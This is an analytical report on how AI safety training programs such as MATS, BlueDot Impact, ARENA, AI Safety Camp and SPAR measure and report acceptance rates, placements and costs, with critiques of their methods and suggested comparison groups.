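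Kidd offered evidence that scholars were not simply after money and status. Mentors of the winter 2023-24 cohort had rated the median scholar's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars at 6 or higher. A rating of 5 described someone who might switch focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient. Another critic answered that many of these mentors worked at the labs and so were poor judges of the problem. Kidd replied that 63% of the scholars rated 5 or lower had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the others. Kidd thought that lab mentors were probably harsher judges and probably also had more scholars with weak commitment. The critic found the second explanation much more likely. The low-rated group was probably only about eight people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

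In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argued that the field needs more people to start organisations because it isn't growing fast enough. The dispute resumed in the comments, where a critic replied that growth was "just shoveling talent into" the frontier labs, and that working there had pressured many researchers to understate the risks. The critic also doubted that safety work at the labs had made their models more likely to stay safe at much higher levels of capability. Kidd answered that the labs' growth was bad for the world, but that it would be worse if safety researchers failed to keep up. He wanted to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one, so that developers have less reason to skip safety.

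MATS could settle part of this disagreement by publishing the number of alumni at each lab, divided into safety teams, capabilities teams and everything else. Repeating the count every year would show whether people on safety teams later move to capabilities, which would test the critics' fear that researchers' values drift once they join a lab. The counts would not show whether a lab's safety team reduces risk or mainly makes the lab look responsible, which is what the two sides disagree about most.

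### Alumni and the people who just missed out

MATS selects strong applicants, many of whom would have found safety jobs without it, so even an accurate placement rate doesn't measure the program's effect. In a forum discussion of how to evaluate such programs, people with experience in global health suggested tracking rejected applicants too, or admitting some of the best applicants by lottery. MATS objected to the lottery because its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and because its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. It added that its goal is to get people into safety careers faster, whether or not they would eventually have got there anyway.

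Following rejected applicants avoids the first objection, since no mentor has to take anyone they didn't choose, and it could measure how quickly people enter safety work as well as the jobs they end up in. MATS has a natural comparison group. In summer 2026, 63 people ranked by at least one mentor received no offer in that round, though some may have got in later from the waitlist. If the rest went into safety work nearly as often and as quickly as the fellows, the program's own contribution would be small. The comparison would favour MATS a little, because mentors had ranked many of the 63 lower. With groups of this size, it would reliably detect only a gap of about 19 percentage points or more, but it would still be better evidence than another survey of alumni alone.

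## BlueDot Impact's courses

BlueDot Impact looked up all 342 people it had offered a place on one of its courses in 2022, and concluded that 123 of them were working roughly full time on AI safety two years later. MATS has instead measured its alumni's careers mainly by asking them, and half or fewer have replied each time. BlueDot has published nothing as detailed about any course after the 2022 one, although most of its participants joined later.

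### The follow-up of the 2022 course

The course was the second round of AI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment, an introduction to alignment research. The AI researcher Richard Ngo designed the curriculum. Two people who later worked at BlueDot ran the course from EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers, an acceptance rate of 76%.

BlueDot staff judged from application forms that 18 of the 342 people (5%) already worked on AI safety. The forms had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. For the later count, staff searched people's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also surveyed alumni in January 2024.

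This method avoids the main weakness of MATS's alumni surveys, because someone who ignored the survey could still be counted through a LinkedIn profile. But anyone who didn't reply and had no public profile was counted as outside the field, which lowers the total. The people who ran the course also decided which work was "AI safety-motivated", and they had a reason to be generous, which could raise the total. BlueDot did not publish how many people answered the survey or how many of the 123 depended on it, so we can't tell which error is larger.

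BlueDot gave the share as 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36.0%. Any denominator from 329 to 336 would give 37%, so staff may have left out a few people or made an error. More importantly, the 342 are people who were offered a place, and BlueDot often didn't know in 2022 who attended. Someone who declined and found a safety job anyway would therefore be among the 123. People who never attended probably entered the field less often than the rest, so the share among those who finished the course was probably above 36%.

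The 36% also includes the 18 people who were already working on AI safety at the start. Of the other 324, 105 (32%) had entered the field. BlueDot calculated the 105 by subtracting 18 from 123, which assumes that all 18 were still working on AI safety in 2024. If three of them had left, there would have been 108 newcomers.

### Twenty people with other plans

BlueDot divided the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for entering the field. BlueDot claimed only that the course helped these people find good roles sooner and do better in them, and it did not estimate how much sooner.

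The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot compared their plans from January 2022 with what they had done since, read the survey responses, and judged that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. In its conclusion, however, BlueDot made this claim about all 20.

This inference has some merit. The applicants wrote down their plans before the course, so hindsight could not have influenced what they wrote. AI safety was also a small field in 2022, and few people with other plans would have ended up in it by chance.

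However, the 20 include people who had done no career planning as well as people who intended to do something else. A student who had not thought about careers but applied for a course on AI alignment was already leaning towards the subject. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the course and the survey, and interest in the risks of AI grew quickly afterwards, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans without the course.

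BlueDot also did not report how many of the 324 had stated no interest, which would help show whether stated plans predicted who entered the field. If the number was 60, then 20 of the 60 entered, about the same share as among the people who had planned to (85 of 264). Stated plans would not have predicted who entered, and BlueDot could not use them to estimate what people would have done without the course. If the number was 200, only 10% of them entered, compared with 69% of those with plans, and the 20 would be exceptions that need an explanation.

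Even then, the course might not be the explanation. As with MATS, the best check would be to follow the people who missed out. BlueDot made no offer to 108 applicants, whose profiles staff could have searched for in the same way. Groups of this size would be large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 14 percentage points. The comparison would be biased in the course's favour, because BlueDot presumably rejected the weaker applicants. However, when Jones checked a few people whom BlueDot had rejected in March 2024, he found that they were seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already done so.

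In the March 2024 round, the number of facilitators limited the number of places. BlueDot rated each applicant on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes" and accepted only some of those rated "neutral". The neutral applicants it accepted should have been fairly similar to those it turned down, so comparing their later careers would give a better estimate of the course's effect.

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. If all 20 entered the field because of the course, that is about £7,500 for each of them. If only half did, it is £15,000 each. Neither figure accounts for any effect the course may have had on the other 85.

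### What "trained" counts

BlueDot Impact's website gives participant figures of 400 in 2022, 900 in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist*, an advert for a job starting in January 2025, mentions a community of over 2,000 graduates. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* preserves the homepage from 20 March 2026, which claimed more than 6,000 alumni. A description copied in April 2026 says BlueDot Impact had trained over 7,000 people, but BlueDot Impact's summary of its work still gave the number as over 5,000 in July 2026, probably because nobody had updated it.

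The website's figures are probably running totals, although they look like yearly numbers. The 2026 figure must be a running total, because BlueDot gives the same number, 10,000, for everyone who has ever taken its courses. If the others were yearly, the total would have reached 4,800 by the end of 2024. Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a recruiter's advert from spring 2026, gives the rate at that time as 3,000 participants a year. Adding a year at that rate would bring the total to about 7,800 by the end of 2025, well above the 6,000 that BlueDot claimed in March 2026. As running totals, the figures imply about 500 new participants in 2023 and 2,600 in 2024.

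The figure of 400 participants for 2022 doesn't match the 342 offers in the follow-up. BlueDot may have counted facilitators. With about eight participants per group, 342 participants would need 43 facilitators, for a total of 385. It may also have counted people from another course.

"Trained" could mean that someone accepted a place, came to one session or finished. The figures for 2024 show how much this matters. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, compared three rounds of the alignment course:

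| Round | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Not published | 17% | Not published |
| March 2024 | 71% | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

For March 2024, "trained" could therefore mean everyone on the course, the 71% who were still attending at session 8, or the 36% who submitted a project. Jones thought attendance fell slightly in June because BlueDot had added a session, making the course a week longer. He attributed the rise in projects to changes in the project phase, such as keeping people in the same group and giving them a proposal template.

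The courses have since become shorter. In 2024, participants had about eight weekly sessions and then a project phase. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the current course takes 30 hours over six weeks or six days, and the project is a separate program that people can apply for afterwards. Fewer people probably drop out of shorter courses, so the total can grow faster without more applicants. Someone who takes the general course on AI strategy, then the technical course and then the project program might also be counted three times. BlueDot does not state whether it removes duplicates or whether the total includes people who took versions of its courses run by local groups.

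BlueDot has also used "train" for a much shorter course. In a 2025 job advert, it said it planned to "train" about 100,000 people a year by 2027 through *The Future of AI*, which is free and which people complete alone in about two hours. BlueDot's current total of 10,000 seems to exclude this course, because BlueDot describes those people as having taken courses with discussion groups. If BlueDot included the short course, the total could increase tenfold in a year.

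### Who gets in

BlueDot has published no overall acceptance rate for any round after 2022. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) described how an AI system scored each of the over a thousand applications for the March 2024 round before staff read them and made the decisions themselves. In a pilot, the system had been as accurate as human scorers. Jones worried that it might be biased against unusual applicants and had added safeguards, but BlueDot had not rigorously tested these safeguards.

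BlueDot may currently accept roughly a quarter of applicants, but this is a rough guess based on two loose figures. Its total grew by about 4,000 between March and autumn 2026, or 500 to 600 people a month, and Jack & Jill's advert mentions more than 100 applications a day, which is at least 2,000 to 3,000 a month. BlueDot could easily replace this guess with the real figure. The AI-written summary of a May 2026 listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* says the operations lead tracks acceptance and drop-out rates.

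The little that BlueDot has published on profession concerns behaviour on the course, not numbers of people. For March 2024, Jones gave average attendance by career stage:

| Career stage | Sessions attended | Without people who never came | Sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| High schoolers | 4.5 | Not published | 3.4 |

The first two columns also imply the share of people who never attended a session. Professionals averaged 7.6 sessions overall and 8.5 among those who attended at least one, so about 11% never attended (1 − 7.6/8.5). The share for undergraduates is 22%. If BlueDot counts everyone it accepted as "trained", its totals include these people.

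PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project (27%), while postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). Jones planned to start favouring PhD students and to keep favouring professionals over undergraduates, so later courses probably had a smaller share of undergraduates than the applicant pool did. In its call for the early 2023 course, BlueDot Impact expected 25% to 50% of participants to come from outside its target groups, but it never published the result. Its more recent *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* told applicants that BlueDot had rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word answers, so effort on the form can outweigh a CV.

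The only comparison by country that Jones published shows that 94% of strong participants came from countries with a GDP per capita above $20,000, against 81% of the others. BlueDot counted participants as strong if they had the highest application rating, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation. Jones suggested that people from richer countries might have had better schooling, more money and time for projects, or better internet connections. The definition also favours good writers, since BlueDot marked projects partly on communication. Jones decided against using country in selection, partly because it seemed unfair.

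BlueDot could publish much more. Its form asks for each applicant's city, so BlueDot could count applicants by country for every round. The form also has a demographic question. BlueDot first took the categories from the British and American censuses, then simplified them because they confused people. Jones kept the question so that BlueDot could one day check whether it treated applicants fairly. BlueDot has published no results from it, and no figures on gender or race from any other source. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which runs to early June, lists nearly 30 posts, and none of their titles suggests a report on applicants or outcomes.

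### How people hear of the courses

In the March 2024 round, 60% of the people BlueDot accepted had heard of the course through a recommendation. The effective altruism community accounted for 20%, other personal referrals for 20%, 80,000 Hours for 15%, and a handful of other sources, including MATS and the YouTube channel Rational Animations, for 5%. Another 8% found the course through search engines. Recommendations accounted for a smaller share of applications, 51%, so applicants who came through a recommendation were about 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as other applicants.

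The gap between individual channels was much larger. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong and 58% from 80,000 Hours, but 15% from Rational Animations and 14% from LinkedIn advertisements. Staff did not normally look at the channel when deciding. Jones thought that applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were more likely to have considered how they could help and to share BlueDot's view of the problem. If so, the form partly selects for people already close to the community, as MATS's signals did. But the people BlueDot accepted from Rational Animations were the most engaged of any group, with 45% missing at most one session, compared with 30% overall.

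For June 2024, BlueDot spent more carefully on advertising. On LinkedIn, it paid £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted application, so it accepted a third of these applicants, up from 14% in March. On Twitter, it paid £136.82 and £345.30, and accepted about 40%. Reddit and Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, produced a few applications, none of which were accepted. BlueDot had also changed the advertisements, so where it advertised only partly explains the improvement. The rise on LinkedIn does show that the acceptance rate for applicants from there isn't fixed.

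BlueDot has published no breakdown of applicants by channel for 2025 or 2026. In 2026 it advertised on the Effective Altruism board for someone to increase applications through partnerships, referrals and public writing, so it was still relying on recommendations at least in part.

### The claim that 25% find impactful roles

BlueDot Impact's only recent outcome figure is a claim on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. The claim was identical in March 2026, when BlueDot had about 4,000 fewer alumni.

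The 25% is hard to compare with the 32% who entered the field after the 2022 course. The 32% comes from a follow-up after about two years instead of six months, covers only AI safety, and is a share of everyone who received an offer. The 25% may include biosecurity roles, since BlueDot now teaches that too, and might also include fellowship places. In *Software Engineer*, an advert from early 2025, BlueDot Impact gave its goal as placing alumni within one year. Six months is a harder test, so the shorter period at least doesn't make the program look better.

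The 25% is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other statements. BlueDot writes on its technical course page that it has trained over 10,000 people and that "100s" now work on making AI go well. A quarter of the 6,000 alumni it had in March would be 1,500 people. Both claims could be true if about a third of participants never graduated, which would lower the number to 1,000, or if the 25% came from one course or from survey respondents.

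BlueDot also wrote in the April 2026 description that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. This figure doesn't measure placements, because BlueDot accepts people who already work at such places, and they would count as graduates working there even if they never changed jobs. For the 2022 course, BlueDot solved this problem by counting the participants who were already in the field at the start.

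### Free places, scouting and grants

The courses are free partly because BlueDot decided against charging in 2024. When staff asked people the most they would pay, answers ranged from $85 to $2,000, and several promising people, many of them civil servants and students, said that any cost would be a barrier. A fee would have removed some of them from the pool and left a larger share of technology workers, whose employers often pay for training. It would probably also have discouraged people who were unlikely to finish.

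Online teaching widens the pool, but Jones noted that participants from poorer countries more often had technical problems. Groups in many time zones let people study part-time alongside a job, while the six-day version suits people who can clear a week. BlueDot has not published how many people choose each format, which would reveal a lot about who takes part. Running courses monthly also affects the outcome figures. About 4,000 of the 10,000 alumni had taken a course since March 2026, so many of them had not yet had six months to find a role.

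BlueDot now also scouts for promising participants during the technical course and introduces them to employers and fellowships. The May 2026 job listing refers to supporting the top 5% into roles. If 25% of graduates find one, most of them must do so without this help. In May 2025, BlueDot Impact (2025) ran a bootcamp that aimed to make people with operations experience candidates for jobs at AI safety organisations. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* describes a project, which BlueDot's chief executive offered to mentor, that would try to persuade groups such as maths olympiad winners and elite military units to commit to AI safety.

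People recruited this way would do well almost anywhere, so they should raise the placement rate whatever the course teaches them. But most of them, like the 20 people from 2022, were not planning to work in AI safety. If they do enter the field, BlueDot can take more credit for them than for someone who already planned to work in it.

Grants complicate the count further. BlueDot Impact reported 77 small grants worth just over $50,000 in total, mostly to participants and facilitators, and said it had approached some of the recipients. Most of the grants paid for computing on research projects. BlueDot has since awarded $12.6 million, and its programs now include career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave their jobs to work in AI safety. The full $12.6 million would pay for between 63 and 630 grants of that size.

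Someone who leaves a software job on one of these grants is working full time on AI safety by most definitions, including the one BlueDot used for the 2022 course. But BlueDot is then paying for the outcome it reports. A one-year grant may lead to a permanent job, or the person may go back to software when it runs out. BlueDot could distinguish these cases by listing the alumni it funds separately and checking a year after each grant ends whether they are still in the field.

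## ARENA, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program

BlueDot's career grants pay for some of the outcomes it reports, while ARENA's placement figures include jobs that participants had secured before the bootcamp began. These made up most or all of the confirmed jobs in the two rounds that had the most of them. ARENA has published a report on each of its last five rounds, from 4.0 in September 2024 to 8.0 in May and June 2026, so its figures are easier to follow over time than those of the other three programs.

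### From 571 applications to six jobs

The report on ARENA 8.0 gives the most detail. ARENA took applications from 24 February to 8 March 2026, ran a coding test until 5 April, held interviews from 6 to 10 April and announced its decisions on 15 April, about six weeks before the program began.

| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 571 | 100% |
| Selected | 35 | 6.1% |
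| Started | 27 | 4.7% |
| Finished | 26 | 4.6% |
| Finished with a confirmed full-time job in AI safety | 6 | 1.1% |
| Got that job after the bootcamp began | 0 | 0% |

ARENA gives no numbers for the coding test or the interviews, so outsiders can't tell which step eliminated most of the 536 people it rejected. This may be deliberate, since ARENA wrote in its 4.0 report that it was keeping some details of selection private to avoid problems in later rounds, presumably because applicants could use them to prepare.

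ARENA also gives two figures for admissions, 30 offers in its summary and 35 people selected in its main text. Eight of the 35 could not attend, which matches the 27 people who started. ARENA aims for about 30 participants per round, so it may have made 30 offers at first and five more as people withdrew. The acceptance rate is 5.3% with 30 offers and 6.1% with 35.

All 26 participants answered a survey on the last day. Six had a full-time job in AI safety starting within four months, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying for jobs and five planned to apply. The remaining participant planned to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity. ARENA called these results "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool".

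All six people with jobs had received their offers before the bootcamp, so those jobs aren't evidence that ARENA helped. The best evidence is that two of the six people in hiring processes said they were in them because they had been at ARENA and its London office. This doesn't reflect badly on the teaching, because few employers would recruit, interview and hire someone within five weeks, and the survey was too early to measure placement. Its response rate was 100%, far higher than in any of MATS's alumni surveys. Surveying the same people a year later would probably get fewer responses but provide much more information about their careers.

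People who already have a job may still gain from the bootcamp. ARENA explained in its report on 5.0 that such participants mostly came because the material would help them do their new jobs better. The number of participants with jobs does not measure whether the bootcamp improved their work.

### Five rounds compared

The table below combines the five reports. A dash means that ARENA's text gives no figure.

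| | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sept 2024 | April 2025 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | May 2026 |
| Applications | About 350 | About 350 | About 280 | About 370 | 571 |
| Selected | 33 | 33 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| Selected, as a share of applications | 9% | 9% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| Took part | 33 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 27 |
| Women | – | – | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Held or were studying for a doctorate | 4 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
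| Over a year as a software engineer | – | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Already working in AI safety | – | 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Confirmed safety jobs at the end | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

ARENA later put the number of applications for 5.0 at about 330, which would raise the rate to 10%. The 29 participants in 7.0 include four whom ARENA had accepted in earlier rounds but who could not attend then.

The two rounds with the most people already working in AI safety also had the most confirmed jobs. Four rounds are too few to establish a pattern, and ARENA's category for such people changed from "AI alignment researchers" to "AI safety work or fellowships", which also covers people who had just finished another program. But the link makes sense if most of the jobs predate the bootcamp. For 5.0, ARENA also counted PhD places as confirmed offers, and some of the people counted were continuing work they had already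 begun.

A better measure of ARENA's effect is the number of people who credit it with a job or a hiring process. ARENA reports that one 6.0 participant found a part-time safety role through the program, and at least two others were in hiring processes because of it. One participant in 7.0 and two in 8.0 also credited ARENA with a hiring process. In total, that is at least six of the 82 people who finished these rounds, or 7%. The true share is probably higher, because this count excludes people who found a job a month later.

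ARENA also asks participants how long it would have taken them to learn the material alone. The average answer in each round was between 9 and 11 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. This measure suits the bootcamp's purpose better than a job count does, but it relies on participants' guesses. One ARENA 8.0 participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, which an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

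### Who takes part in ARENA

ARENA's participants have shifted from software engineers towards academics. In ARENA 4.0, ten of the 33 participants had more than four years' experience as software engineers, and four had or were studying for a doctorate. In ARENA 8.0, 12 of the 26 who finished had or were studying for a doctorate, eight were at master's level and six at bachelor's level. One was working as a software engineer when the bootcamp began. Participants came from fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

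The change hasn't been steady, since there were 11 people at doctoral level in 5.0 and seven in each of the next two rounds. ARENA did not plan the rise in 5.0 but thought it might have come from favouring applicants who had already engaged seriously with AI safety. It took four undergraduates in 6.0, when they did unusually well in selection, and one in 7.0. Participants in 6.0 were aged 18 to 53.

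Applications rose by 54% between ARENA 7.0 and 8.0, while the number of people selected hardly changed. The average 8.0 participant rated their own knowledge of neural networks before the bootcamp at 5.7 out of 10, down from 6.2 in 7.0 and 6.8 in both 5.0 and 6.0. If ARENA mainly chose people for their knowledge of machine learning, this rating should have risen in 8.0.

ARENA doubted that the cohort was weaker and suggested that doctoral researchers from outside AI safety were especially aware of what they did not know. This is possible, but the 5.0 cohort had almost as many people at doctoral level and just as many already in AI safety, and its participants rated themselves more than a point higher. ARENA may have put more weight on its other main criterion, how likely someone is to work on AI safety instead of general AI development. Average coding test scores would help to show whether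 the cohort was weaker, at least at programming, and ARENA could publish them without revealing anything useful to applicants.

Women made up 22% of participants in ARENA 6.0, 34% in 7.0 and 27% in 8.0. The rise in 7.0 was a difference of four people, which chance could easily produce, though ARENA described it as a significant change. Across the three rounds, 23 of 82 participants were women (28%), which is compatible with a long-run share between about 19% and 39%. ARENA gives no gender figures for applicants, so it is unclear whether women had a better or worse chance of admission than men.

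ARENA lists where its participants came from but not how many came from each place. Participants in 8.0 came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. Earlier lists include Kenya, South Korea, Israel, Georgia and the Philippines. These lists are not enough to confirm ARENA's description of its cohorts as geographically diverse. The 8.0 list, for example, would be the same if 21 of the 26 participants had come from the UK. Some entries also overlap, such as Poland and the EU in the 7.0 list.

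ARENA advertises on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety channels such as Slack groups, and through its own mailing list. It chose these narrow channels so that most of the people it reaches already know something about AI safety. It hasn't reported how many applicants or participants came from each channel, so readers can't tell whether the mailing list or the job board caused the jump to 571 applications.

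### What five weeks in London does to the numbers

ARENA selected 133 people for rounds 5.0 to 8.0, and 26 of them (20%) did not attend the round they were selected for. Most had personal reasons. In 6.0, three people deferred to the next round and one took a job instead. Visa problems also reduced the number who came to 5.0. People who do come to the residential bootcamp almost always stay. Only one of the 27 in 8.0 left early, and average daily attendance in 5.0 was 96%. By contrast, most people who drop out of an online course like BlueDot's do so after it starts.

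ARENA announced 4.0 only two months before it began, and several participants said this made it hard to get five weeks off work. ARENA concluded that it had probably missed strong applicants. It has since given people about six weeks between the offer and the start, which is still short for anyone who needs an employer's permission. Doctoral students can probably rearrange five weeks more easily, which might explain some of the shift towards academics.

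People who were selected but couldn't come are also a useful comparison group, because they met the same standard as those who came. About 22 of the 26 had not taken part by summer 2026. ARENA could look up what they are doing now and compare them with the 111 people who started. The comparison would be imperfect because someone who stays away for a new job differs from someone who can't get a visa. With so few people, it could also reliably detect only a gap of about 33 percentage points or more. Adding applicants who narrowly missed selection would help.

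*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an outside review of 17 programs, found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group, and that only two reported response rates for the surveys behind their outcome figures. The reviewer used AI to help with the search and checked each figure by hand.

Placement can also fall for good reasons. Two participants in ARENA 4.0 finished the bootcamp less sure that AI safety was right for them, and ARENA considered this useful because they had tested their fit at a comparatively low cost. A reader objected that five weeks with all expenses paid is not a cheap test compared with a hackathon, and asked how much the program had cost. ARENA replied that it was confident of being among the most cost-effective technical programs. The objection is fair if the purpose is only to test fit, but most participants come mainly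 to learn.

*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course that covered parts of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks. The course admitted 21 of 46 applicants (46%) without interviews and took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars to discourage dropping out. Its acceptance rate was about seven times ARENA's, mostly because it had far fewer applicants.

### AI Safety Camp

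According to AI Safety Camp, its eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026, with teams working on projects chosen in advance. The program has no residence and no central cohort with a shared curriculum. Anyone with a project idea and some research experience could apply to lead a team. Once the organisers had accepted a project, its leader reviewed the applications to join and chose the team.

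AI Safety Camp's latest application figures are for its tenth edition, in 2025. The organisers reported 405 applications for 32 projects on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. Applications were up 65% and projects up 19% on the previous edition, so the ninth edition had about 245 applications for about 27 projects.

Other counts for the ninth edition differ slightly. In a fundraising post published during the edition, AI Safety Camp counted 130 participants in 26 projects. After the edition ended, its *Funding case* reported 150 participants and said that applications had opened for 29 projects, so three projects may not have found a team. The extra 20 participants could be late arrivals, people the first count left out, or a result of rounding.

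If all 130 to 150 participants were among the 245 applicants, the acceptance rate was between 53% and 61%. If the 130 include the 26 project leaders, who applied separately, only 104 applicants joined a team, or 42%. For the tenth edition, 32 projects with teams of the same size would have had room for 128 people besides the leaders, or 32% of the 405 applicants. The camp was therefore probably harder to enter in 2025 than in 2024, but its estimated acceptance rate was still about five times that of ARENA 8.0.

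The number of applications varies widely between projects. The tenth edition averaged about 13 per project, but a project on a popular topic may have had 50 and one on an obscure topic three. All three of those applicants might have been accepted, while someone with the same skills was rejected from the popular project. The number of places also depends on how many people want to lead teams. The organisers thought they could grow to 40 projects for the eleventh edition, but *AI Safety Camp 11*, an unofficial listing by Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, includes 27.

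Project leaders also influence which fields participants come from. Projects in AI Safety Camp's ninth edition ranged from interpretability to copyright litigation, and four aimed to restrict companies' AI development. One project in the eleventh edition was to make short YouTube videos. A lawyer or a video editor could therefore be a strong applicant to the camp but have no chance at ARENA. A table of participants' degrees would mainly reflect which projects the organisers had accepted that year.

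The organisers say that the camp supports new researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, the field's two main centres. The format suits this, since participants need no visa and, according to the tracker, commit only 10 hours a week. But only a count of participants by country or city could show whether most come from outside those two centres.

### What AI Safety Camp's alumni cost

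AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy. In their fundraising post, the organisers quoted a preliminary estimate that the camp produces one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. Arb has less reason to flatter the program than its own staff do, but the organisers paid for the work and chose which result to quote. The estimate depends heavily on who counts as a new researcher and how many of them would have entered the field anyway.

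Other figures allow a rough check of Arb's estimate. Ellen asked donors for between $20,000 and $90,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* in early 2026. If $90,000 covers a full edition, the estimate implies three to seven new researchers per edition. The tracker reports that alumni have found 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. Over ten finished editions, that is about four jobs per edition, which fits the estimate. However, the tracker's figures are undated, and early editions may have had very different budgets.

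If these numbers are about right, only 2% to 6% of participants in a camp of 130 to 150 people become AI safety researchers because of it. MATS advertises higher placement rates, but those include people who would have entered the field anyway, whom Arb's estimate is presumably meant to exclude. AI Safety Camp is also very cheap, at $600 per participant for an edition with 150 people and a $90,000 budget, so it can be a good use of money even with a low success rate.

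Arb's range is close to what BlueDot's 2022 course cost per person who had other plans but entered the field. The two estimates use different definitions, so they can't show which program is more efficient.

### SPAR

SPAR is also remote and part time, but established researchers propose the projects and choose the mentees. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025. For autumn 2025, it announced over 80 projects and expected to accept more than 200 mentees. For spring 2026, it announced over 130 projects, including its first on biosecurity, and called the round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

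The autumn 2025 forecast works out at about 2.5 mentees per project. At that rate, 130 projects would have room for about 325 mentees, roughly three times the 108 people who accepted places at MATS in summer 2026. SPAR may be the largest fellowship by number of people without being the largest by amount of research, because its mentees work part-time. If they averaged 10 hours a week for 13 weeks, 325 mentees would do about 42,000 hours of research, while MATS's 108 fellows would do about 43,000 hours in ten 40-hour weeks.

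Before applications closed for autumn 2025, SPAR forecast that an applicant's chance of acceptance would rise from 13% to 33% with the number of projects they applied to. If SPAR accepted 200 people, and few people applied to more than ten projects, the applicant pool had between about 600 and 1,540 people. It was probably nearer 1,540 if most people applied to only a few projects. Because this estimate relies on a forecast, the real number could lie outside the range.

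SPAR's mentors review applications as they arrive, and SPAR advises people to apply early. This makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret, because equally good applicants can have very different chances depending on when they apply. A mentor who has two places and fills them in the first week never considers someone who applies on the last day. If keener people apply earlier, some of their advantage comes from timing.

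SPAR accepts undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, and many of its mentees have no research experience. Mentors tend to look for either a technical background, such as computer science, physics or biology, or knowledge of policy, law or economics. More than 30 of its roughly 80 projects in autumn 2025 were about AI policy, so SPAR probably admits a much larger share of people from law and the social sciences than ARENA does.

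Placement is a poor measure for a program like SPAR. Students who do it alongside a degree will usually still be studying when it ends, and people with jobs will usually still have them, so a survey on the last day would mostly record what participants had been doing before they applied. It would be more useful to know how many mentees finish their project, publish it, or go on to a full-time fellowship within a year or two.

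### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic runs its own fellowship in AI safety research. The main difference from the other programs is that Anthropic can hire its fellows. In 2025, a participant in ARENA 6.0 said the most valuable part had been getting to know mentees from programs including MATS, LASR and Anthropic at the London office they shared.

A placement rate means something different for the Anthropic Fellows Program than for MATS or ARENA, because Anthropic decides both who becomes a fellow and who gets a job at the company. MATS and ARENA can recommend people to employers but can't give them jobs at an AI lab. Anthropic also sees each fellow's work for months before deciding whether to hire them, so the fellowship works as a long trial period. If the company admits people it already hopes to hire, many will end up working there even if the fellowship teaches them nothing.

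Suppose a company's fellowship has 24 fellows and the company hires six of them. It can accurately report that 25% joined the company. If it would have hired four of the six through ordinary interviews, the fellowship led to only two extra hires, or 8% of the fellows. The company may still have gained a lot, because it knows more about the people it hired than it would have learned from interviews. AI safety as a whole gained less, since four of the six would have done the same work anyway.

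The rate also depends on how many vacancies the company has, so a hiring freeze could reduce it to zero even if the fellows were equally good. The 18 people whom the company did not hire may be working on safety at a university, a government institute or a rival lab. Judging the fellowship by its hiring rate would mean counting all of them as failures, although they may be the people whose careers the fellowship changed most.

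## Programs that recruit in particular countries or communities

MATS and ARENA hold their full-time programs in Berkeley and London, and some people who would be accepted can't travel there. Several other programs reach these people by running bootcamps in other regions or teaching online, and some recruit mainly within one community.

### Getting into the United States

MATS (2023) told applicants for its winter 2023-24 cohort that they could come on a B-1 business visa, which allowed a stay of up to 180 days. Citizens of countries in the US visa waiver program, such as France and Japan, could instead apply online, get an answer in three days and stay for up to 90 days, but citizens of India, China, Brazil and Nigeria could not. Most mentors took applications until 17 November and the research began in Berkeley on 8 January, so applicants who needed a visa had at most about seven weeks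 to get one. In the 2025 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS offered its London office to scholars who couldn't get a US visa in time.

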